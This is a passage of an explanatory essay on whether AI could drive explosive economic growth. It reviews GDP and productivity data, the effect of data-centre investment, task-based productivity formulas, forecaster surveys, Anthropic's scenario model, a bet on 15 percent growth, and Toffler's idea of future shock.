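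Cyberattacks could destroy output directly or frighten companies into using less AI. Damage alone would have to leave the economy 36 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been to cut average growth over a decade from 15 percent to 10 percent. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, and detected no increase after the release of Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. The poll doesn't cover attacks since September, and a survey of individuals could easily miss damage to a bank or a power grid.

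Binder's doubling times all assume that technology stands still. If they are right, double-digit growth does not strictly require automated research. This is the best argument against the need for automated research, but it works only if robots can do nearly all industrial work, so it makes economy-wide automation even more important. Automated research might, however, be the quickest way to develop such robots.

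Binder treats a few years of slow diffusion as negligible because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But a few years matter a great deal in a forecast for the next 10 to 15 years. If AI that could run factories arrived in 2030 and the build-out took five years to gather speed, growth could pass 10 percent in time to prove Moll and Imas wrong. If the AI arrived in 2040, their forecast could hold even if Binder were right about everything that followed.

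## Has AI sped up growth so far?

AI has sped up American growth only slightly so far, and most of the effect comes from companies paying to build it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. That means output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months, a pace that would produce 4.3 percent growth if it lasted a full year. The first estimate was 3.4 percent, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision partly to the AI buildout and investment in software. But one strong quarter doesn't establish a lasting speedup, because quarterly growth varies widely. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent two quarters later.

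Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide to whether AI helps people produce more. In the United States it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, but by only 2.4 percent over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is well above the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

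### The effect of building AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it proves useful. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and on computers and communications equipment. That is 1.3 percent of GDP more than if spending had followed its trend from 2015 to 2022.

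Most of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company buys $100 of foreign servers, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract $100 of imports, so GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 percent of the extra spending, which removes about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 and leaves 0.3. He then uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to include side effects, such as builders spending their wages and higher interest rates holding back housing. These roughly cancel out, and GDP ends up about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom.

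Share prices have risen too, and people with more valuable shares spend more. Including this effect doubles the boom's total boost to the level of GDP since mid-2024 to about 0.6 percent, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. In the model, if the construction boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower in the following year.

Furman's figure could be too low. In a companion page, *What If?*, he warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calmer times. Subtracting imports may also remove too much. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but other companies make them abroad. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that official figures miss most of the value of this design work. Correcting this would raise recent US growth by about 0.3 percentage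 points.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* gives a much higher figure, with AI investment raising GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. If that figure counts imported equipment at full value, as its size suggests, subtracting imports at Furman's share would reduce it to about 0.3 percent.

### The effect of using AI

None of these figures includes what people gain by using AI. Furman sees some signs that AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large."

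The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more confident. Fortune (2026) reports that in February he estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase." The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing by 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, which implied that each worker was producing more. But fourth-quarter growth turned out to be the 0.2 percent mentioned above, so productivity grew less than it had seemed to.

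The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. Productivity growth picked up before generative AI was in wide use, and Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the pickup mostly reflects older factors. Furman guessed in a July 2026 interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity growth since 2019 (冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). Productivity rose by around 14 percent over the same period, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the gain.

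The same article quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who finds that AI has not raised TFP. Labour productivity can rise without TFP growth if workers have more equipment, and Mihov calculates that TFP did not drive the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it fell in 2026. His calculation predates the strong third quarter.

Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI, but no link between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide*). Furman's explanation is that companies are at different stages of adopting AI. Most hardly use it yet. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and are less productive for now, because the extra hours haven't raised output. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well.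 If that 10 percent became 20 percent more productive and another 10 percent became 5 percent less productive, average productivity would rise by just 1.5 percent.

Managers may also overestimate their gains from AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that measured improvements were smaller than executives perceived.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

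A study might find that AI makes some task 30 percent cheaper. To turn this into an estimate for the economy, economists need to know how many tasks AI affects and how often companies will find it worth using. Daron Acemoglu used a simple formula for this in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same one later that year:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × cost saved × labour share

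The formula includes the labour share because it treats AI as saving labour costs, which are only part of the cost of production. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
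| Average cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Acemoglu multiplies 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 to get a total gain of 0.0066 over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Aghion and Bunel multiply 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 to get 0.068, or about 0.7 points a year. Each of their inputs is higher than Acemoglu's by at most a factor of three, but multiplying them produces a tenfold gap. Changing only the share of tasks affected, from 0.20 to 0.60, would raise Acemoglu's ten-year estimate to 2 percent.

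The two estimates imply that GDP would be about 1 percent and 10 percent higher after ten years, counting the extra investment that higher productivity brings.

Events since 2024 support the higher inputs, though not decisively. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which should make more tasks worth automating and increase the saving on each. If Furman is right that AI has already added half a point to productivity, that is a large part of Acemoglu's ten-year total. But his figure is a guess, and companies still use AI lightly.

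The formula can't be used to judge whether growth will explode, because it measures a one-time saving on existing tasks and leaves out the feedback loops through research and through machines that build machines. Even if AI did every task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of only 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year over ten years. The formula also leaves out new products, which may already matter. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported that their gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

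### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

An economy close to a singularity should look different from an ordinary one, even before growth becomes extraordinary. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such differences and concluded that the singularity was "not near." The economist proposed six signs:

- capital easily replaces labour
- productivity growth rises
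- capital's share of income rises
- capital grows faster than output
- information technology becomes a larger share of capital
- official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth

Capital's share of income is a useful test because the two main views of AI imply opposite changes in it. If output is limited by its weak links, the tasks where productivity is lowest, capital's share would eventually fall unless machines kept taking over new tasks, whereas if machines could easily replace people, it would rise towards 100 percent.

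The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps the tests for productivity growth, capital's share and information technology, and drops the other three. Two of those are hard to measure, and the third, the ratio of capital to output, could move either way because a fully automated economy might get more output from each machine. It also adds new indicators, for a total of 12, which the lab graded as follows on 1 July 2026.

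| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

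The supply-chain measures trace spending on a product back through every supplier and add up the share that goes to owners of capital. If machines could make more machines without human help, that share would be 100 percent for those machines. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of the self-copying factories that could double output every year or two.

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation," and the two indicators it grades as strong are weaker evidence than the grade suggests. An indicator is graded strong if it is higher than in at least 95 percent of simulations in which it fluctuates around its 2010 level. One that has risen steadily for decades will therefore tend to score well whether or not AI made it rise faster, and both strong indicators are continuing old upward trends. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the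 third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947, but it had already been declining for a long time. Interest rates are ambiguous too. They rise when people expect to be much richer and so have less reason to save, but heavy spending on data centres also raises them.

### Why a great discovery barely moves GDP

AI's results in science look much more dramatic than these indicators. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's resolution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

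GDP includes spending on research, but statisticians generally value research that nobody sells at what it cost to produce. Suppose a proof would have taken a team of mathematicians ten years and $15 million, and AI finds it for $1 million. GDP would then include $1 million of research instead of $15 million. So as AI makes discoveries cheaper, each one adds less to GDP at the time it is made.

The larger gains come later, when people use the discovery to make something better or cheaper. With the microprocessor, those gains took about 25 years. Some discoveries never have much practical effect. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true, so proving it may change few of engineers' methods.

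Still, the proof is strong evidence that AI can do research at the highest level, at least in a field where a computer can check every step. In the idea production function, this is a sharp rise in research effort in mathematics. It is much less clear whether it will speed up technological progress across the economy, since most useful research also needs experiments and equipment. With delays this long, ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is weak evidence against much faster growth in the 2030s.

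### What GDP misses

Some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. If someone uses a chatbot to do a tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, the return still gets done, but GDP falls by $300 unless the person spends the money on something else. A free chatbot adds nothing to consumer spending, however useful it is. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains for households from online shopping and good home internet, and free AI services could bring similar gains.

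Statisticians also struggle to measure new and rapidly improving products. Korinek and McKelvey cite a study by the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that official American figures had overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. Overstating inflation means understating real growth, but an error of that size in an industry that made up 3 percent of the economy would lower measured GDP growth by only about 0.07 percentage points a year.

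AI is improving much faster than telephones did. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector's output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. They start with spending on AI computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. The price of running AI at a given level of performance fell by about 94 percent a year, so each dollar bought about 16 times as much AI work as the year before. With spending also rising, the amount of AI work people could buy grew about 39-fold a year. Training new models became about three times as efficient each year, which, combined with the growth in spending, means training output grew roughly sevenfold a year. Assuming that labs split their computing evenly between running models and training them, total AI output grew more than 20-fold a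 year.

As Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge, these figures measure performance on tests, not economic value. If a company uses cheaper AI to write longer replies to the same customers, its AI use rises sharply but its output hardly changes. AI is also mostly something businesses buy to make other products. GDP counts only final products, to avoid counting the same work twice, so better AI shows up in GDP only if those products become better, cheaper or more plentiful.

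According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs used the revenues of AI infrastructure companies to estimate that AI had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022, most of which official figures had missed. The full amount was only about half a percent of one year's GDP.

Errors like these could hide a modest increase in growth. But if the economy were growing 20 percent a year and the official figure were 2.5 percent, statisticians would be missing more than 17 percentage points every year. Epoch AI estimates that they now miss 0.3 points from chip design, which could rise to 2 points by 2028. Korinek and McKelvey expect the measurement problem to grow if AI can work without people, because the supply of human workers would no longer limit how much output could go unmeasured.

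## What growth do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Most professional forecasters expect the American economy to keep growing at about its usual pace. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund predicted US growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, assuming that demand for AI would cool somewhat (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). In a regular survey of macroeconomists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School, the most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and respondents thought a collapse in AI spending was its most likely cause (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026).

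Forecasts like these look only a year or two ahead. They also don't reveal what the forecasters would expect if AI improved very quickly.

### What if AI surpassed people by 2030?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put that question to five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. It described three ways AI might develop by 2030:

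- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, can finish years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario and predicted growth in total GDP, both overall and for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

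| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance, including 14 percent for rapid progress. Yet they expected growth of 2.5 percent, only slightly above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. They most often explained this by saying that new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecast is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

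The rapid-progress forecasts for 2025–29 are five-year averages, so they imply a sharper acceleration than they seem to. If growth stayed at 2.3 percent through 2027, it would have to reach 4.8 percent in both 2028 and 2029 to match the economists' average forecast of 3.3 percent for the period.

The forecasts for 2045–49 are harder to explain. By then, AI that surpassed people at most work would have existed for at least 15 years. Even if it spread only as fast as electric motors did in factories, the late 2040s would be in the middle of the change. Slow adoption alone doesn't explain a forecast of 3.5 percent. Economists must also expect weak links, ageing or government policy to hold growth down, or some may expect a burst of growth in the 2030s that is over by 2045. The survey wouldn't show such a burst, because it didn't ask about the years in between.

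No group's median forecast came close to explosive growth, but medians can hide extreme views. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI expert saw a 10 percent chance of growth above 9.3 percent in 2045–49, and some experts expected growth far above 10 percent. Models of AI and growth often produce similarly skewed results. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares an economy with autonomous AI workers to one where AI only assists people. Through 2045, the economy with autonomous workers grows a mean of 3.8 percentage points faster per year, but the median gap is 2.6 points because a few simulations produce enormous growth.

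The survey has some weaknesses. About 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, and only two of the economists who completed it came from the list of well-known ones. The survey website also showed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn forecasts towards the historical average.

Newer surveys have found mostly similar views. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In February 2026 the panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the earlier respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that about 80 percent of each group the institute surveyed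 expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. That question wasn't about GDP, though, and a world with 5 percent growth could still look familiar after four years.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them and their assumptions. The table shows five, including one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

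| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points higher | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points higher | Cuts costs by about 30% on the tasks where people use it |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points higher | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | Rises to about 18% | Can do all work within 20 years |
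| Epoch AI's GATE model | Rises to about 30% | Can do most tasks within 20 years |

The high figures come from forecasts in which AI does most or all work. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, if Acemoglu believed that AI would soon do every job, he would expect very fast growth too. The figures at the bottom of the table aren't necessarily predictions. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

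Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They measured the spread of economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 and divided it into four parts. Each economist had given a range as well as a best guess, so the researchers could separate each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
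| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists disagreed roughly fifty times as much about AI's economic effects as about AI progress. However, most of the spread came from the uncertainty each economist expressed about their own forecast.

The 0.3 percent is small partly because these economists expect even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it a 20 percent chance. If both expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent without it, their forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both instead expected 20 percent growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 2.3 points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid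 progress therefore affects growth forecasts much more among people who think it would transform the economy.

Some of the disagreement about economic effects may really be disagreement about AI itself. The rapid scenario combines advances in software and robotics, and respondents who departed from it usually assumed better software and worse robots than it describes. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect on their result. But robots could make a very large difference to growth, so two economists who pictured different robots might give very different answers for the same scenario.

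Even with these problems, the survey is strong evidence that forecasters would still disagree about growth if they agreed about AI. The median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent even when the survey described AI that surpasses people at most work. Cunningham's explanation fits the published forecasts better, because they rest on very different assumptions about how much AI would do.

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, divides the dispute into three questions: which tasks AI can learn, how quickly institutions will let people use it, and whether it can automate research. On the first question, Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, whose success is simple to check, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate the average person. Korinek thinks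 tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep learning harder ones as developers add data and computing power. The survey's rapid scenario largely assumes that Korinek is right about this, so respondents' forecasts for it mostly reflect their views on the other two questions.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The model from Korinek and colleagues turns assumptions about AI into growth figures for the years up to 2030. Its users choose:

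- what share of tasks AI can affect
- how widely people use it on those tasks
- how much more productive it makes each task
- how often it replaces workers instead of helping them
- how many new tasks it creates for people

They also set how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs. The model then compares the result with an economy that has no AI and grows by about 2 percent a year.

Anthropic's economics team built the model, so the company's staff are estimating the effects of a technology it sells. The paper states that its views are the authors' own, and outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the GDP figures for three scenarios, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports how much work AI does in each.

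| Scenario | Share of all tasks done with AI in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | US GDP in 2030, in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | $34.1 trillion |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | $36.3 trillion |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32.4% higher | $44.4 trillion |

In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, it could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. The extreme scenario probably requires both AI that improves itself and very fast adoption. Almost all the differences between the scenarios appear after 2027, so growth in 2026 can't show which is most accurate.

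The model can't produce a singularity, because its users choose the pace of AI progress beforehand. Discoveries in the model make workers more productive but don't speed up automation, so they can't start a feedback loop. Physical tasks also slow research, and the scenarios stop in 2030 and leave out advanced robots. As a result, faster research raises output per worker by well under 1 percent, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate.

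The model could also be too optimistic. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it counts only what the economy can produce, not whether people can afford to buy it. If many people lost their jobs and spent less, companies might sell less and cut more jobs. Some of the economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

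In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI. The questions included when AI would be able to do each of eight mental tasks and how widely people would use it. With the typical respondent's answers as inputs, the model projects that GDP will be about 10 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents gave answers that fit the extreme scenario.

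Spread over four years, a 10 percent gain adds about 2.4 points to annual growth, bringing it to about 4.4 percent. But when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast was 2.4 percent. The surveys were several months apart, and AI improved in between. People may also not have worked out what their views of AI imply for growth, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out. Either way, similar people can seem optimistic or cautious depending on whether a model is used to calculate growth from their views of AI or they forecast growth themselves.

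### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that AI could raise American GDP from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) quotes him admitting that this sounds "very outlandish." The figure comes from the extreme scenario, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 shows the calculation in *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026). GDP would reach $33.5 trillion without AI, and multiplying that by 1.324 gives $44.4 trillion. AI would therefore account for about $11 trillion of the increase, and ordinary growth for the rest. Total growth would have to average about 9 percent a year from 2026 and reach 15 percent by 2030.

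Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) called the $44 trillion figure a forecast by one of the company's models. But Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. Clark also linked the figure to scientific breakthroughs and new industries, which the model hardly includes. Nearly all the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from AI doing mental work that people do now.

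The number may not be Clark's own best guess, either. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an earlier interview on Conversations with Tyler, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent because he expected the physical world to change slowly. Dario Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is far higher, and well above what AI experts in the survey expected even with rapid progress.

Leaders of AI companies see new models before the public does, which is a reason to take their views of AI progress seriously. They also profit when investors expect a great deal from AI. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, roughly equal to American GDP. The leaders' growth forecasts may still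 be right, but they need support from evidence that outsiders can check.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Ben Moll made a bet on explosive growth, and three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise Moll's side wins.

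| Betting on fast growth | Stake | Betting against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The bet measures growth from the previous peak so that a rebound after a recession doesn't count as fast growth. If output per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 20 percent, it would be only 8 percent above its old peak, and MacAskill wouldn't win. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people. The stakes rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

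At odds of four to one, each side breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. MacAskill and Moll could both reasonably take the bet if they put the chance at 25 and 15 percent respectively, so MacAskill doesn't have to think explosive growth is likely, nor Moll that it's impossible. People betting on fast growth might also want better odds than their beliefs suggest, because the payout would matter less to them if an economic boom had already made them rich.

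In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output per person would be growing by very close to 15 percent in 2030, and growth would have three more years to pass the bet's threshold. But the bet separates only the most extreme outcomes from the rest, so Moll would win even if output per person grew by 10 percent every year, which he considers extremely unlikely.

### Does being right about AI help in forecasting growth?

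In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he too greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. He predicted a top score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

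This is a good reason to give more weight to company leaders' predictions about AI, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about growth, because most of what Todd checked doesn't depend on how the wider economy responds. A model can score 94 percent on a mathematics test before any factory has changed how it works. Revenue is more closely related to GDP, but $100 billion is only about 0.3 percent of the American economy, so even a large error in forecasting it would hardly affect a growth forecast. Kurzweil was right that computers would keep improving exponentially, but the boom he expected from them didn't come.

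The economists in the survey, like most people, probably underestimated AI, but correcting that would change their growth forecasts little. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent. Their growth forecasts would be badly wrong only if they were wrong about what powerful AI does to an economy.

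No forecaster has a track record of predicting growth with AI that surpasses people at most work, because no economy has ever had such AI. Forecasters who expect 2 percent growth can point to 150 years of history, which deserves considerable weight. But their rule would fit that history just as well if growth were about to change.

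## Why is rapid change disorienting, and do people get used to it?

A growth forecast gives little sense of what living through the growth would be like. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. A plane crosses the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, thirty new states write constitutions within a year.

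If the Cuban Missile Crisis had lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Technological change at ten times the usual pace would be disorienting because people would still think, talk and learn at the old speed. If everything sped up equally, people included, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology takes the full hundred years to advance, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Education would suffer, since a student who started a four-year degree in 1925 would graduate into a world with the technology of 1965.

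They don't claim that such a decade would be worse than an ordinary one, and they think AI advisers could help people make decisions. People in the imaginary 1920s have no AI to explain nuclear physics to them. The exercise shows how little time people would have, but it can't show how they would feel or whether they would get used to the pace.

### Steep ahead, flat behind

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects people to get used to rapid change. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he argued that technological progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards." For example, people who are amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon ask when it will write a good novel. He expects the 2030s to be very different from any earlier time, though people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

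*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman thought the singularity had begun. By "singularity" he meant AI surpassing people, not the infinite output of growth models. He thought it could begin while daily life still seemed normal, whereas Kurzweil pictured an unmistakable break.

Altman is right about the shape of the curve. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times bigger in ten years and was about a thousandth of its present size ten years ago, whatever year you start from. The same is true of something that doubles every 35 years, over 350 years in each direction. The curve has the same shape at any speed, but human lives don't get longer or shorter to match. Over a 40-year career, an economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes 2.2 times as big, while one growing at 30 percent becomes about 36,000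 times as big.

People reacted calmly to chatbots, which is evidence that they get used to new products quickly. It is much weaker evidence that they would get used to losing an occupation, and Altman himself expects "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away."

In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, which he published in his newsletter (*Import AI 458*), Jack Clark of Anthropic described feeling "vertigo" when he looks at a graph of AI progress. He had gone on paternity leave in November 2025, and when he came back in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it. He said that the way people work at Anthropic now changes radically every three or four months, and that some of them change roles several times a year.

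Clark thinks people can either "explore the future" by working out what they want from AI, or "retreat from the present" by dismissing it and having to react later. As part of his own exploring, he gave an AI system his newsletter archive, and it now produces in minutes the kind of charts that used to take him weeks. He finds this thrilling, though someone who makes charts for a living might not. He also said slowing AI down to give people more time would probably be good, if countries could coordinate it.

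Anthropic is a good place to find out whether people can cope with this pace in favourable conditions, but not in harsher ones. Its staff chose the work, keep their jobs when their roles change, and gain money and status as AI improves. Clark admits he was lucky to have a ten-year hobby that AI could build on.

### Toffler's disease

The best-known name for this kind of disorientation is "future shock," which the American writer Alvin Toffler defined as the stress and disorientation that come from "too much change in too short a time." According to Kirkus Reviews, which quotes that definition, he coined the term in a 1965 magazine article and then spent five years on a book about it.

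Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), compares the disorientation of rapid change to culture shock. In a strange country, the cues that people use to get through the day without thinking stop working. "Yes" can mean no, for example, and a fixed price can be negotiable. A traveller can go home, but someone whose own society has changed can't, and if it keeps changing, they may never finish learning the new cues. Toffler thought this "future shock" might become the most important disease of the future, and expected millions of ordinary people to suffer from it by 2000.

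An early reply came in another essay called *Future Shock* (1971), archived under the initials of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. It distinguishes change in technology from change in how people live. A nuclear power station is a great technical advance, but a light switch works the same way whether the electricity comes from uranium or coal. By that standard, the period of rapid change was 1890 to 1930, when electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio came into common use. Television mostly did more of what radio had done. On this account, the stress of the late 1960s came from social and political upheaval, and slowing technology would have been the wrong remedy. The music historian Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, also finds it curious that Toffler wrote so much about technological change and so little about social change.

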